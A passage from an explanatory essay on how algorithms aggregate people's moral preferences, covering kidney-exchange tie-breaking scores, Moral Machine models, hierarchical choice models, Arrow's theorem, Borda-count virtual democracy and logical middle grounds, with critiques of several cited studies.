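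Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of the pairs found a match, with or without the scores. With the scores, patients with profile 1 got a kidney nearly twice as often as those with profile 8. Almost all of the scores' effect was on the pairs that are hardest to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The participants' moral preferences therefore mattered mainly for patients who were already at a disadvantage because of their blood type. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this is a reason for or against using such preferences, and they present the system as a proof of concept.

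### Adding up the scores

The algorithm adds the scores of the patients in a matching, but the survey only asked people to choose between two individual patients. Suppose the exchange can save either two patients with profiles 1 and 8, the best and the worst, or two with profiles 2 and 3, which are both good. The scores add up to 1.00 for the first pair and 0.34 for the second, so the algorithm saves the first pair.

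But the logarithms of the scores describe the same Bradley–Terry model, and they are the utilities in its usual form. If the algorithm adds those instead, it saves profiles 2 and 3:

| What the algorithm adds up | Profiles 1 and 8 | Profiles 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | **1.00** | 0.34 |
| Square roots of the scores | **1.05** | 0.81 |
| Fourth roots of the scores | 1.23 | **1.26** |
| Logarithms of the scores | −5.89 | **−3.71** |

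The logarithms' negative signs don't affect the comparison, because both options save two patients and adding the same constant to every patient's number would raise both totals equally.

All four rows put the eight profiles in the same order, and we can't tell from the survey which row to use. The scale is therefore arbitrary, but in this example it determines who gets the kidneys. To find out what people think about saving one pair of patients rather than another, a researcher would have to ask them directly.

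The scores also mix up how many people prefer a patient with how much they prefer that patient. If every participant favours a young patient over an old one, they never choose the old patient and the ratio of the two scores grows without limit, whether they think the young patient's claim is slightly better or vastly better. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore object to treating choice probabilities as social values. They add that the system contains no explicit aggregation of preferences and no vote. Freedman and colleagues regard fitting the scores as a way of aggregating moral judgements, which it is, but nobody chose it for its merits as a way of settling disagreements.

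Freedman and colleagues noticed the problem of scale themselves, and tested how much it matters by replacing the scores with equally spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. These numbers also favour profiles 2 and 3 in the example above. Yet the simulated exchange matched each profile about as often as before, and other numbers in the same order also made little difference.

This is probably because most ties require choosing between two patients, so only their order matters. The scale can matter only if two matchings differ by at least two patients and neither group is better person for person. Such cases seem to have been too rare in the simulation to noticeably affect the results.

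So the objection is correct, but it matters little in practice as long as the scores only break ties. If somebody used them to decide how many people to save, it would matter a great deal. The other seven scores add up to 0.48, so one patient with profile 1 would outweigh seven patients, one from each of the other profiles. With the equally spaced numbers, any two patients would outweigh any one.

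### What pooled answers hide

Pooling can also mislead when the choice is between two patients. Suppose 60% of people prefer patient A by 2 points of utility and 40% prefer patient B by 5 points. On average, B's utility is 0.8 points higher. But in a Bradley–Terry model, people who prefer a patient by 2 points already choose that patient 88% of the time, and a 5-point preference raises this only to 99%. If everyone answers once, 53% of the answers favor A, and a pooled model ranks A above B.

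A population in which everyone prefers A by just 0.12 points would also choose A 53% of the time, but only half of those people would give the same answer twice, compared with 87% in the divided population.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study this problem for rankings of language models, where users compare two models' answers. Earlier work showed that with one comparison per user, even an unlimited number of users may not be enough to find the model with the highest average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repetitions needed per user grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. Each tenfold decrease in Δ therefore adds only a fixed number of repetitions per user.

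Estimating each user's utilities by maximum likelihood, within the range the utilities can take, and then averaging them is an obvious method, but it does much worse. The estimates for users with extreme preferences are too moderate, because they can err towards the middle but not beyond the limit. Averaging over more users doesn't remove this error. The number of repetitions this method needs grows with 1/Δ², so it needs a hundred times as many when the difference Δ is ten times smaller.

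These results depend on two assumptions that may not hold for moral questions. Aiyer and Shao assume that a person's repeated answers are independent, but someone who remembers a question may repeat their earlier answer. They also assume that everyone's answers are equally noisy, so someone who answers more predictably than others would get too much weight.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person can be enough to find the option with the highest average utility. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the paper makes more assumptions. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features, that the researcher can ask about any combination of features, and that everyone's vector of weights has the same length. The last assumption means that nobody cares more overall than anyone else. Without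 noise, choices could never reveal such a difference, because doubling all of a person's weights changes none of their answers.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person can't show how much people's utilities differ. This matters to anyone who wants to avoid options that are good on average but terrible for some. For example, half the people in one population might always favour the younger patient and half the older, while in another population half always favour the patient with more dependents and half the one with fewer. If each person compared one pair of patients who differed in both age and number of dependents, both populations would split evenly on every pair.

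Asking each person two questions distinguishes the populations. In the population divided over age, someone who chose the younger patient when that patient had more dependents will choose the younger patient again when that patient has fewer. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of weights, given enough people.

Freedman and colleagues' survey has 28 answers from each participant, so it contains a lot of information about how people differ. A pooled model loses this information because it ignores who gave which answer.

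### Estimating a distribution of weights

The model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine data uses this information. It assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution that describes the person's group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the vector of the group's average weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The matrix Σ_g records how much group members differ in how they weigh each feature, and which weights are correlated. For instance, people who give extra weight to infants probably also give extra weight to pregnant women, so a person's answer about one is evidence of how they weigh the other.

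Economists call a choice model with randomly distributed weights a mixed logit. If the variances of the weights are zero, everyone has the same weights, as in an ordinary pooled model. *MixDPO* (2026) applies this idea to training language models. It draws the strength of preferences from a distribution instead of assuming that all the preferences in a dataset are equally strong.

Kim and colleagues estimate the group's distribution and its members' weights together. Suppose a person's own few answers suggest a weight of 2.0 on some feature, with an error variance of 1.5, while weights in the group have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If the errors are roughly normal, the best estimate averages the two numbers, each in proportion to one over its variance:

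(2.0/1.5 + 0.5/0.5) / (1/1.5 + 1/0.5) ≈ 0.9

The estimate is much closer to the group's mean than to what the person's own answers suggest. With ten times as many answers, the error variance would be about 0.15 and the estimate would rise to about 1.7. An ordinary penalty on large weights works similarly, but it pulls everyone's weights towards zero, while the hierarchical model pulls them towards the group's mean and estimates the strength of that pull from the data.

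To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors to the website and drew groups of 4 to 128 people from them. They fitted the model to the first eight answers from each person in a group and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the groups got larger. Separate models for each person didn't improve with group size, because each was fitted to only one person's answers, and they predicted less accurately than the hierarchical model. A pooled model with the same features was also less accurate than the hierarchical model, which suggests that the differences between people were large enough to be worth modelling even with eight answers each.

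The groups in this test were random samples of visitors, so the test doesn't show whether countries or cultures have norms of their own. In a separate check with 1,727 American visitors, people took longer to decide the dilemmas where the model gave both outcomes similar odds. This fits the idea that the model had identified the choices they found difficult.

Accuracy improves overall but gets worse for people with unusual views. If someone's views are far from the group's mean and they answer only eight questions, the model estimates their views as closer to the mean than they really are. A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of a group wants to favour the young strongly and the other half wants to ignore age, the fitted distribution is centred on a moderate preference for the young, which nobody in the group has.

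A model can allow for such camps by having several sets of weights. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) takes this approach for choices about who should get humanitarian aid first. Its model has eight sets of weights on seven moral criteria and mixes them according to each person's background. Real people's true weights are unknown, so Nowak simulated 5.6 million survey sessions by people with known preferences and types. The model put the seven criteria in the right order but only partly recovered the hidden types, with an agreement of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

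Nowak built types into the simulation, so the test shows that the method can find types when they exist, but not that real people come in types. Nobody has yet fitted the model to real answers, and the planned survey will collect far fewer answers than the simulation did. At that smaller scale, Nowak plans to compare the model with a hierarchical mixed logit, which belongs to the same family as the model by Kim and colleagues.

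### Drawing weights at random

Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, applies a distribution of weights to the kidney survey described above. Under the pooled scores, the exchange always ranks a patient with profile 1 above one with profile 2, although some participants chose profile 2. Freedman, also the first author of the pooled study, calls it unrealistic to assume that one utility function can capture what a society wants.

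The new model has three weights, for being 30 years old, drinking rarely and having no cancer. They follow a normal distribution across the population, and Freedman looks for the distribution that best explains the answers. The likelihood of one participant's answers is:

L = average over w of [ P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × … × P(answer 28 | w) ]

The model multiplies before it averages, so a single set of weights has to account for all 28 of a person's answers. This is how the model uses the fact that the answers came from the same person.

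The exchange then samples from the distribution instead of averaging it. Whenever a new patient and donor join, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent the views of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's own. As in the pooled study, the scores only break ties between matchings that save the most patients.

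Freedman compared this algorithm with the pooled scores and with equal weights for everyone, in 50 simulations of five years each. Freedman measured success by the average rank of the patients who got a kidney, from 1 for the most preferred of the eight profiles to 8 for the least. The median was 3.24 with randomly drawn weights, 3.66 with pooled scores and 4.06 with equal weights. All three algorithms matched about 62% of patients. Freedman concludes that drawing weights from the distribution satisfies the population's preferences better.

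However, the measure favours this method, because Freedman ranks each patient by the same randomly drawn weights that the new algorithm used to choose the patient. The new algorithm therefore maximises nearly the same quantity that it is scored on, while the pooled algorithm makes its choices without those weights.

Suppose 80% of people prefer patient X to patient Y, 20% prefer Y, and only one of them can get a kidney. The pooled algorithm always chooses X. If we grade it by the preferences of a random person, its choice has an average rank of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The sampling algorithm draws a random person and chooses that person's favourite. If we grade it by the same person's preferences, its choice always has a rank of 1, the best possible.

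Now suppose a second random person grades the sampling algorithm instead. The algorithm chooses X 80% of the time, for an average rank of 1.2, and Y 20% of the time, for an average rank of 1.8. Its overall average rank is 1.32, which is worse than the pooled algorithm's 1.2.

The same reasoning applies to the survey whenever the exchange has to choose one patient. Each participant compared every pair, so the pooled scores rank the profiles by how often people chose them. The profile with the highest score therefore also has the best average rank among participants, and sometimes choosing another profile can only make that average worse. Matchings with several patients are more complicated, and Freedman's simulations don't include a test with independently drawn weights. Without such a test, the improvement from 3.66 to 3.24 is not evidence that the participants would prefer the results.

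A better argument for drawing weights at random is that people in the minority sometimes get their way. Patients with unpopular profiles benefit too. The pooled algorithm almost always found a kidney for patients with profile 1, and random weights brought the eight profiles' chances of getting one closer together. But whether a patient gets a kidney then depends partly on whose values the algorithm happens to draw. And because a normal distribution has no limits, some draws may be values no participant holds, such as a strong preference for heavy drinkers.

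### Do individual models predict better?

If people disagree a lot, we should expect models of individuals to predict answers better than a model of the group. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, compared the two using kidney surveys from Duke University, with 30 participants in one survey and 80 in the other. They used a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. These are the accuracies:

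| | First survey: individual models | First survey: group model | Second survey: individual models | Second survey: group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.9% | **90.9%** |
| Random forest | 91.5% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Neural network | 91.7% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 87.0% |

The individual models were more accurate than the group model in five of Sheraz and colleagues' six comparisons. The exception was XGBoost on the second survey, where the group model was one percentage point more accurate. Sheraz and colleagues still conclude that the individual models consistently outperformed the group model on both surveys. They report significance tests only for XGBoost, and they count a highly significant difference on the second survey in favour of the individual models, although according to their own table it favours the group model.

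All the gaps are under two points, but this is weak evidence that people mostly agree about kidneys or that one set of weights fits everybody. The group model's inputs included each participant's age group, gender, politics, religion and city, as well as the time of the answer. With only 30 or 80 participants, a few of these facts may be enough to identify one person, so the classifiers could learn separate rules for different people.

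The Moral Machine models by Agrawal and colleagues are better evidence of how well one model can represent a whole group, because they had no information about who was answering. A model that valued every character equally predicted 57% of decisions. With one value for all humans and another for all animals, it predicted 63%, and with a separate value for each type of character, 73%. Even a neural network predicted only 77%. We can't compare these figures directly with those for kidneys, because the Moral Machine dilemmas may be harder to predict, but they leave a much larger share of decisions that differences between people could explain.

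Repeated questions may also have raised the accuracies in the kidney surveys. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session and made up about one question in ten. Sheraz and colleagues set aside 20% of the answers for testing, and they don't mention keeping all repetitions of a pair together in one set. If they split the answers at random, nearly every repeated pair in the test data also appeared in the training data, often with the same person's earlier answers. If this raised accuracy on repeated pairs from, say, 80% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise by one point, as large as most of the gaps in the table.

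The attention checks may have had a similar effect. The recorded values for life gained include −1, which makes little sense for an ordinary patient, so it probably marks these checks. If so, Sheraz and colleagues left some very easy questions in the data. Cousins and colleagues, who removed the repeated pairs from surveys with the same features, got only 86% and 85% with random forests fitted to individuals. But these results aren't directly comparable either, because Sheraz and colleagues also gave their classifiers the differences between the two patients, which makes the task easier.

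A fairer test would keep all copies of a pair on the same side of the train-test split and give the group model no information about who is answering. Even then, average accuracy would not measure how well a model represents the group. Suppose nine people out of ten always favour the younger patient and the tenth always favours the older one. A pooled model that always predicts the younger patient is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong about every answer the tenth person gives.

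## How are conflicting preferences turned into one decision?

Suppose three people rank three patients who all need the same kidney:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Y | Z | X |
| Carla | Z | X | Y |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are deciding which of three patients, X, Y or Z, should get a kidney. Ana and Carla prefer X to Y, Ana and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Carla prefer Z to X. Whichever patient they choose, two of the three people prefer another. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. Each person's own preferences are consistent, so the cycle comes from disagreement between them.

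A pooled Bradley–Terry model can't represent the cycle. If each person compares each pair once, each patient appears in six of the nine answers and wins three. The best fit reproduces these win totals, so it gives all three patients the same utility and predicts an even split on every pair. A group that really is evenly split on every pair would produce the same fitted model.

Cycles need at least three options. With two options, as in every Moral Machine dilemma, a majority vote gives a clear answer unless it ties. But a program that decides many cases by majority vote could still choose X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, and no single ranking of the three fits all those choices.

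### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A voting rule is a procedure that turns many rankings into one collective choice, or into a collective ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for producing a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It always produces a ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking has A above B.
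- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where they put C.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting on each pair violates the first condition. Many other rules violate the third, including the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, one person ranks five patients A, B, C, D, E, and another ranks them D, E, A, B, C. Patient A gets 4 + 2 = 6 points and patient D gets 1 + 4 = 5, so A wins. If B and C drop out, A gets 2 + 0 = 2 points and D gets 1 + 2 = 3, so D wins. The winner changes even though neither person changed how they rank A against D, and B and C would not have received the kidney anyway.

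A weaker version of the third condition lets the collective order of two options also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that the only rules satisfying this weaker condition and a few others, including equal treatment of all voters and of all options, are the Borda count, its reverse, and a rule that always declares a tie.

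Arrow's theorem applies only to voting rules that start from rankings. A group can still use such a rule to make decisions, but the rule will fail at least one of the four conditions. A rule that adds up utilities can meet all four, but it has to assume that one point of Ana's utility is worth the same as one point of Ben's.

### Averaging 1.3 million models

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that uses utilities in this way. They started with 18,254,285 comparisons that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, whether it is crossing legally, how many characters of each of the 20 types it contains, and how many it contains in total.

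For each person, they fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model with 23 weights by maximum likelihood. Then they averaged all the sets of weights:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A car facing a dilemma would use the average weights w̄ to calculate the utility of each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest utility. Because utility is linear in the weights, each outcome's utility under w̄ equals its average utility across the 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights in advance because a car with failed brakes has only a split second to decide, too little time to evaluate a million models.

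The researchers wanted a summary model whose predicted rankings match the mix of rankings in the whole population. They found no straightforward way to calculate one, so they matched utilities instead. They prove that averaging people's weights brings the summary's utility for each option as close as possible to the average of everyone's noisy utilities. But the average of a million noisy utilities is almost a fixed number, however much people disagree, so this criterion doesn't account for the spread of opinion from the start.

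If Ana, Ben and Carla each give the three patients utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, every patient has an average utility of 1, so averaging turns their cycle into a tie.

### Why the voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues call the last step of their system a vote, though the voters are imaginary. The summary model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options, and they treat each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking.

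For example, suppose the summary model ranks three options at random in the way that the Bradley–Terry model compares two, and that the scores of A, B and C (the exponentials of their utilities) are 3, 2 and 1. This extension to rankings is known as the Plackett–Luce model. An electorate of 60 would look like this:

| A above B | Voters | The same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
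| A, B, C | 20 | B, A, C | 15 |
| A, C, B | 10 | B, C, A | 5 |
| C, A, B | 6 | C, B, A | 4 |

In every row, more voters hold the ranking that puts A higher. Noothigattu and colleagues say that A swap-dominates B if each ranking with A above B has at least as many voters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. This is much stricter than requiring a majority to prefer A to B. In the Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models, an option swap-dominates every option with equal or lower utility, because all options have the same kind of noise.

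Their main theorem is that the option with the highest utility wins or ties for first place under every voting rule with three properties. The rule must treat all voters alike. It must be neutral, so that exchanging the names of two options exchanges their results. And it must be monotonic, meaning that if some voters move a winning option up their rankings, it still wins and no losing option becomes a winner. Many common rules qualify, including the Borda count, plurality (the option with the most first places wins), and Copeland's rule (the option that beats the most others by a majority wins).

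The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a rule accepts B but not A in the electorate above. If the surplus voters in each row (5, 5 and 2) exchange A and B in their rankings, B moves up and A moves down, so by monotonicity the rule still doesn't accept A. Now 15 voters rank A, B, C and 20 rank B, A, C, and the other rows have also reversed, so the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged. Since the rule accepted B before, neutrality requires it to accept A now, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for A and C, and since the rule has to accept something, it accepts A.

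The theorem is correct, but it applies to the summary model's imaginary voters, not to the people who answered the questions. The averaging in that model removes the conflict that makes real voting rules disagree. Its voters all have the same weights and differ only by random noise, so a majority prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher utility, and there can be no cycles.

An example from Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, helps to show this. Eleven people rank three options:

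| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

A wins under Copeland's rule because it beats both B and C by six votes to five. But B wins under plurality, with five first places to A's four, and under the Borda count, with 14 points to A's 12.

Now suppose we average people's utilities before applying the rules. If each person gives the three options utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in order of preference, the averages are 1.27 for B, 1.09 for A and 0.64 for C. In a Thurstone–Mosteller model with these utilities, 57% of the imaginary voters prefer B to A, and B wins under all the rules. The rules now agree only because averaging put B ahead and removed the real majority for A.

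Averaging evenly spaced utilities is equivalent to the Borda count. Fitted utilities are not evenly spaced, so people with larger weights have more influence. In the previous section's population, which split 60–40 between A and B, a vote favours A, but B has the higher average utility. Choosing B might be right if the minority cares more. However, the size of someone's fitted weights mostly reflects how consistently they answer, so averaging gives extra influence to predictable people, and nobody has argued that they should have it.

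Fioravanti and colleagues extend the theorem to other kinds of noise and to weaker conditions than swap dominance. They first show that seven well-known rules can accept an option while rejecting another that a majority likes at least as much, because majority preferences in real electorates can form cycles. When the rankings come from a single model of a suitable kind, these rules all choose the same options. Fioravanti and colleagues think this agreement helps justify a machine's decision. This seems too generous, since the rules would agree under any model of this kind, including one that represents the population badly.

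The summary also avoids the problem with patients who drop out. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when an electorate is based on such a model and the Borda count or Copeland's rule picks the winner, removing options never changes the result as long as a winner is still available. This matters for a machine that faces a different set of options each time. The guarantee covers only the summary, so real voters can still produce the problem, as the two people who ranked five patients did.

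### How accurate is the summary?

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging on 3,000 dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's features. For each dilemma, they compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count on rankings drawn from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

These figures measure how much information the averaging loses, assuming the individual models are correct. They don't measure how often the system chooses what real people would choose, so we can't compare the 98.2% with the 76% or 77% of individual decisions on the same website that Agrawal and colleagues predicted.

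If people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, the average person prefers whichever of two options the majority prefers, which makes such high agreement less surprising. The two methods can differ only when the weights are lopsided, as in the 60–40 example. The test still suggests that such cases are rare among the fitted models.

Whether the individual models are any good is a separate matter. To test the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated people with known weights, fitted models to their answers, and then held a Borda count among five options. The table shows how often the fitted models elected the same winner as the true weights:

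| Simulated people | Features | 30 comparisons each | 100 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 | 10 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

The simulated people had linear utilities and normally distributed noise, exactly as the model assumes. Even so, with 20 features and 30 comparisons per person, elections using the fitted models produced the wrong winner a quarter of the time. The real visitors' data had 23 features and an average of only 14 answers per person.

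Fourteen answers can't determine 23 weights. One weight is redundant, because the total number of characters is the sum of the 20 counts. Each answer shows only that the other 22 probably lie on one side of some boundary. If the 14 questions are different enough, some set of weights will reproduce all 14 answers, even if the person answered by tossing a coin. Many other sets also reproduce them but predict the opposite choice in the next dilemma.

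When a model fits a person's choices perfectly, its weights can also grow without limit unless large weights are penalized, and Noothigattu and colleagues don't mention a penalty. Without one, that person's influence on the average depends on when the fitting algorithm stops.

Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few to model each person accurately. They suggest using data from the whole group to improve each person's model, as Kim and colleagues do in their hierarchical model. They also expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out when they combine the models.

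This is plausible for random errors. Doubling the number of simulated people raised accuracy with 30 comparisons from 84% to 89%, and 1.3 million people might produce a reasonable average even if no individual model is reliable. But averaging does not remove errors that the models share. For example, all of the models are linear, so none can represent the effect of an accompanying adult that Agrawal and colleagues found.

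A better test would use dilemmas that hundreds of visitors have answered and check how often the average weights favour the majority's actual choice. The Moral Machine data contain such dilemmas, so this would not need a new survey.

### Voting without averaging

Another approach is to keep the individual models and use them to hold a vote on every decision. In this plain form of virtual democracy, a program predicts how each person would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, used it to help a charity decide where to send donated food, a task with few voters and no split-second decisions. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Moral Machine system. The team writes that the summary step in that system had made the choice of voting rule "a nonissue", possibly with a significant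 loss of accuracy.

Virtual democracy needs reasonably accurate models of the voters. In the food project, each person answered about 100 comparisons, and the models predicted roughly 90% of answers correctly. With the Moral Machine data, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) treats each country's model as one voter, because individual models based on 13 answers are too inaccurate. It also avoids averaging, partly because averages can underweight minorities.

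Without a summary, the choice of rule matters again. Kahng and colleagues look for a rule whose result on the predicted rankings is likely to match its result on people's true rankings. They assume that each person has their own true ranking and that predictions follow the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking with d pairs in the wrong order has a probability proportional to φᵈ. The predictions are almost always perfect when φ is close to 0 and random when φ is 1.

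For a given φ, the model is most likely to misorder options that are close together in someone's ranking. With ten options and a φ of 0.5, the prediction orders two neighbouring options correctly 67% of the time, and the first and last options 99% of the time. The average accuracy over all pairs is 84%.

A single accuracy figure therefore doesn't determine φ. φ would be 0.11 if the charity's 90% applied to neighbouring options, but about 0.5 if it applied to options four places apart. Kahng and colleagues deal with this by proving their Borda count result for any such distance.

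Many well-known rules follow the majority on every pair whenever the majorities don't form a cycle. They include Copeland's rule and the rules named after Kemeny, Slater and Schulze. Kahng and colleagues prove that prediction errors can reverse the results of all these rules even when the true majorities are large. The idea behind their proof also works with 100 people and ten options:

| | First | Second | … | Last |
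|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | A | B | … | J |
| 40 people | B | C | … | A |

The true vote between A and B is 60 to 40 in favour of A. The 60 people who prefer A rank B right after it, so with φ = 0.5 a third of their predicted rankings put B above A. The other 40 people rank B first and A last, so their predicted rankings almost always put B above A. The expected predicted vote is therefore about 40 for A and 60 for B. Adding more people in the same proportions makes it more certain that B wins the predicted vote.

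The Borda count gives B an average of 8.4 points per person and A 5.4. With the prediction errors, the expected averages are 7.6 and 5.2, so B stays well ahead. A prediction that swaps two neighbouring options changes each one's score by only one point. Kahng and colleagues prove that if the average scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance that the predictions reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. The required gap depends on how accurate the models are.

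They also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 options. When all the true rankings varied around a single common ranking, no reversals occurred for φ up to 0.3. With more noise, reversals became more common, but the chance of one fell quickly as the gap in Borda scores grew. They simulated only the Borda count, so the case against the other rules rests on the proof.

Robustness here means that prediction errors don't change the result, not that the result is right. In the example, B wins the Borda count with or without errors, even though 60 of 100 people prefer A. This stability is no advantage to someone who thinks the majority should get its way. Kahng and colleagues say that their two theorems are not directly comparable, because a gap in Borda scores is different from a majority on a pair. The Borda count's robustness is a good reason to use it if one has no strong view about which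 rule is fairest. Kahng and colleagues adopted it for the food charity and add that it is easy to explain to users.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) credits Conitzer and Sandholm with an older argument for the Borda count. Suppose one option is objectively the best, and the probability that a voter ranks it in a given place halves with each step down the ranking. If the voters' errors are independent, the likelihood that a given option is the best doubles with every Borda point, so the option with the highest count is the most likely to be the best. This argument treats all disagreement as error. The argument by Kahng and colleagues seems to suit moral questions better, because it lets each person have their own true ranking and treats only the predictions as having errors.

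### Do prediction errors cancel out?

The Borda count theorem also assumes that the prediction errors for different people are independent. But all the voters' models use the same features and often the same formula. If the features leave out something most people care about, most of the predictions will be wrong in the same direction.

Adding more voters doesn't help much in that case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) studies committees that accept or reject proposals that are either good or bad. It shows that if members' votes are positively correlated beyond what the proposal's quality explains, the error rate of a majority vote doesn't fall to zero, however many members join. This setting is simpler than a moral dilemma because it has a right answer, but predicted votes with shared errors have the same problem.

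On public consultation websites, participants vote on only a small share of the proposals, and some sites use models to fill in the missing votes. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods on 14 consultations in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*. For each proposal, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the approval rate from the votes people had cast, then checked whether the rate was still inside this interval after a model had filled in the rest.

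A method's accuracy at predicting single votes was almost unrelated to how many approval rates it kept within their intervals (R² = 0.05). The most accurate method, a neural network that treats the votes as a graph, ranked only fifth on the second measure. No method kept more than 95% of the approval rates within their intervals in any consultation.

For example, if 80% of people support a proposal and a model predicts that everyone does, the model gets 80% of the votes right but makes a contested proposal look unanimous. Lequeu and colleagues guard against this by counting errors on supporters and opponents equally, but subtler distortions remain.

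Their test treats the people who voted on a proposal as a random sample of all the participants, so a model could fail it by correctly predicting that the others have different views. The participants also voted on policies such as taxes and healthcare, agreeing or disagreeing with one proposal at a time, and nobody seems to have run a similar test on moral dilemmas. Still, the results are a reason to check the group's predicted decisions as well as the predictions for individuals, rather than assume that errors cancel out.

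More data per person may help. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) simulates models that vote for absent people in a long series of decisions. The results came closer to those with real turnout when the models learned from more rounds of earlier votes. But when Lequeu and colleagues gave their methods more votes per participant, individual predictions improved while the share of plausible approval rates hardly changed. This suggests that part of the problem comes from the methods rather than a lack of data.

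### Looking for a middle ground

Averaging and voting both produce a decision that some people reject. In *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, George and Ozaki (2025) instead look for statements that all sides could accept. Their method uses logic, without utilities or probabilities.

Suppose one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person prefers the reverse. The first person's view implies a weaker statement that both can accept, which is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children with no dogs. The second person may care most about the number of humans, which is five on both sides, and have chosen the second group only because of the dogs.

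George and Ozaki define a middle ground as a set of such statements. Each one must follow from what some participant said and must not contradict any single statement by anyone else. The set must be consistent, include at least one statement that isn't true by assumption, and be as strong as these conditions allow. If the participants don't contradict each other, the middle ground is everything they said.

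Sometimes two people's preferences allow no compromise. Suppose one person cares only about whether a patient has dependents, and another only about whether the patient has waited a long time. George and Ozaki assume that people rank features, or groups of features, by importance, and that having more of a feature never counts against an option. In one version of this model, everything that follows from the first person's view contradicts the second person's, except what the assumptions already imply, such as that a patient with dependents and a long wait has a stronger claim than one with neither.

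There can also be several middle grounds that contradict each other, for example when two people disagree about two separate comparisons. The first person's two preferences may together imply a preference about a combined case, and the second person's may imply the opposite. Each implied preference is compatible with any one of the other person's statements taken alone, so each can be part of a middle ground, but they can't both be part of the same one.

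If people compare options strictly one feature at a time, a computer can quickly check whether a middle ground exists. If they may also add features together, for example by counting adults and children together as humans, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

George and Ozaki present the middle ground as a first step in resolving a conflict and note that it may not be enough to make a decision. The middle ground could help a committee find out where its members really disagree before they set priorities for a kidney exchange. The exchange would still need a vote or an average for the pairs of patients that it leaves undecided.

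## Whose views does the aggregate lose, and can that be repaired?

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer patient A to patient B, and the other 40% strongly prefer B:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 10 |
| **Mean** | **0.6** | **4.0** |

Everyone always chooses the patient they prefer, so A gets 60% of the answers. A pooled Bradley–Terry model puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, although B's mean utility is more than six times as high.

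Because these people answer the same way every time, even repeated questions can't reveal how strongly they feel. If the 40% preferred B by one point instead of ten, they would give the same answers, but A would have the higher mean, 0.6 to 0.4.

### Can we compare how strongly people feel?

The mean favours B only if a point of utility represents the same amount for everybody. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi (1955) seems to support adding utilities, and Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues rely on it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Under this theorem, if a group's preferences over gambles follow the usual axioms of rational choice, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

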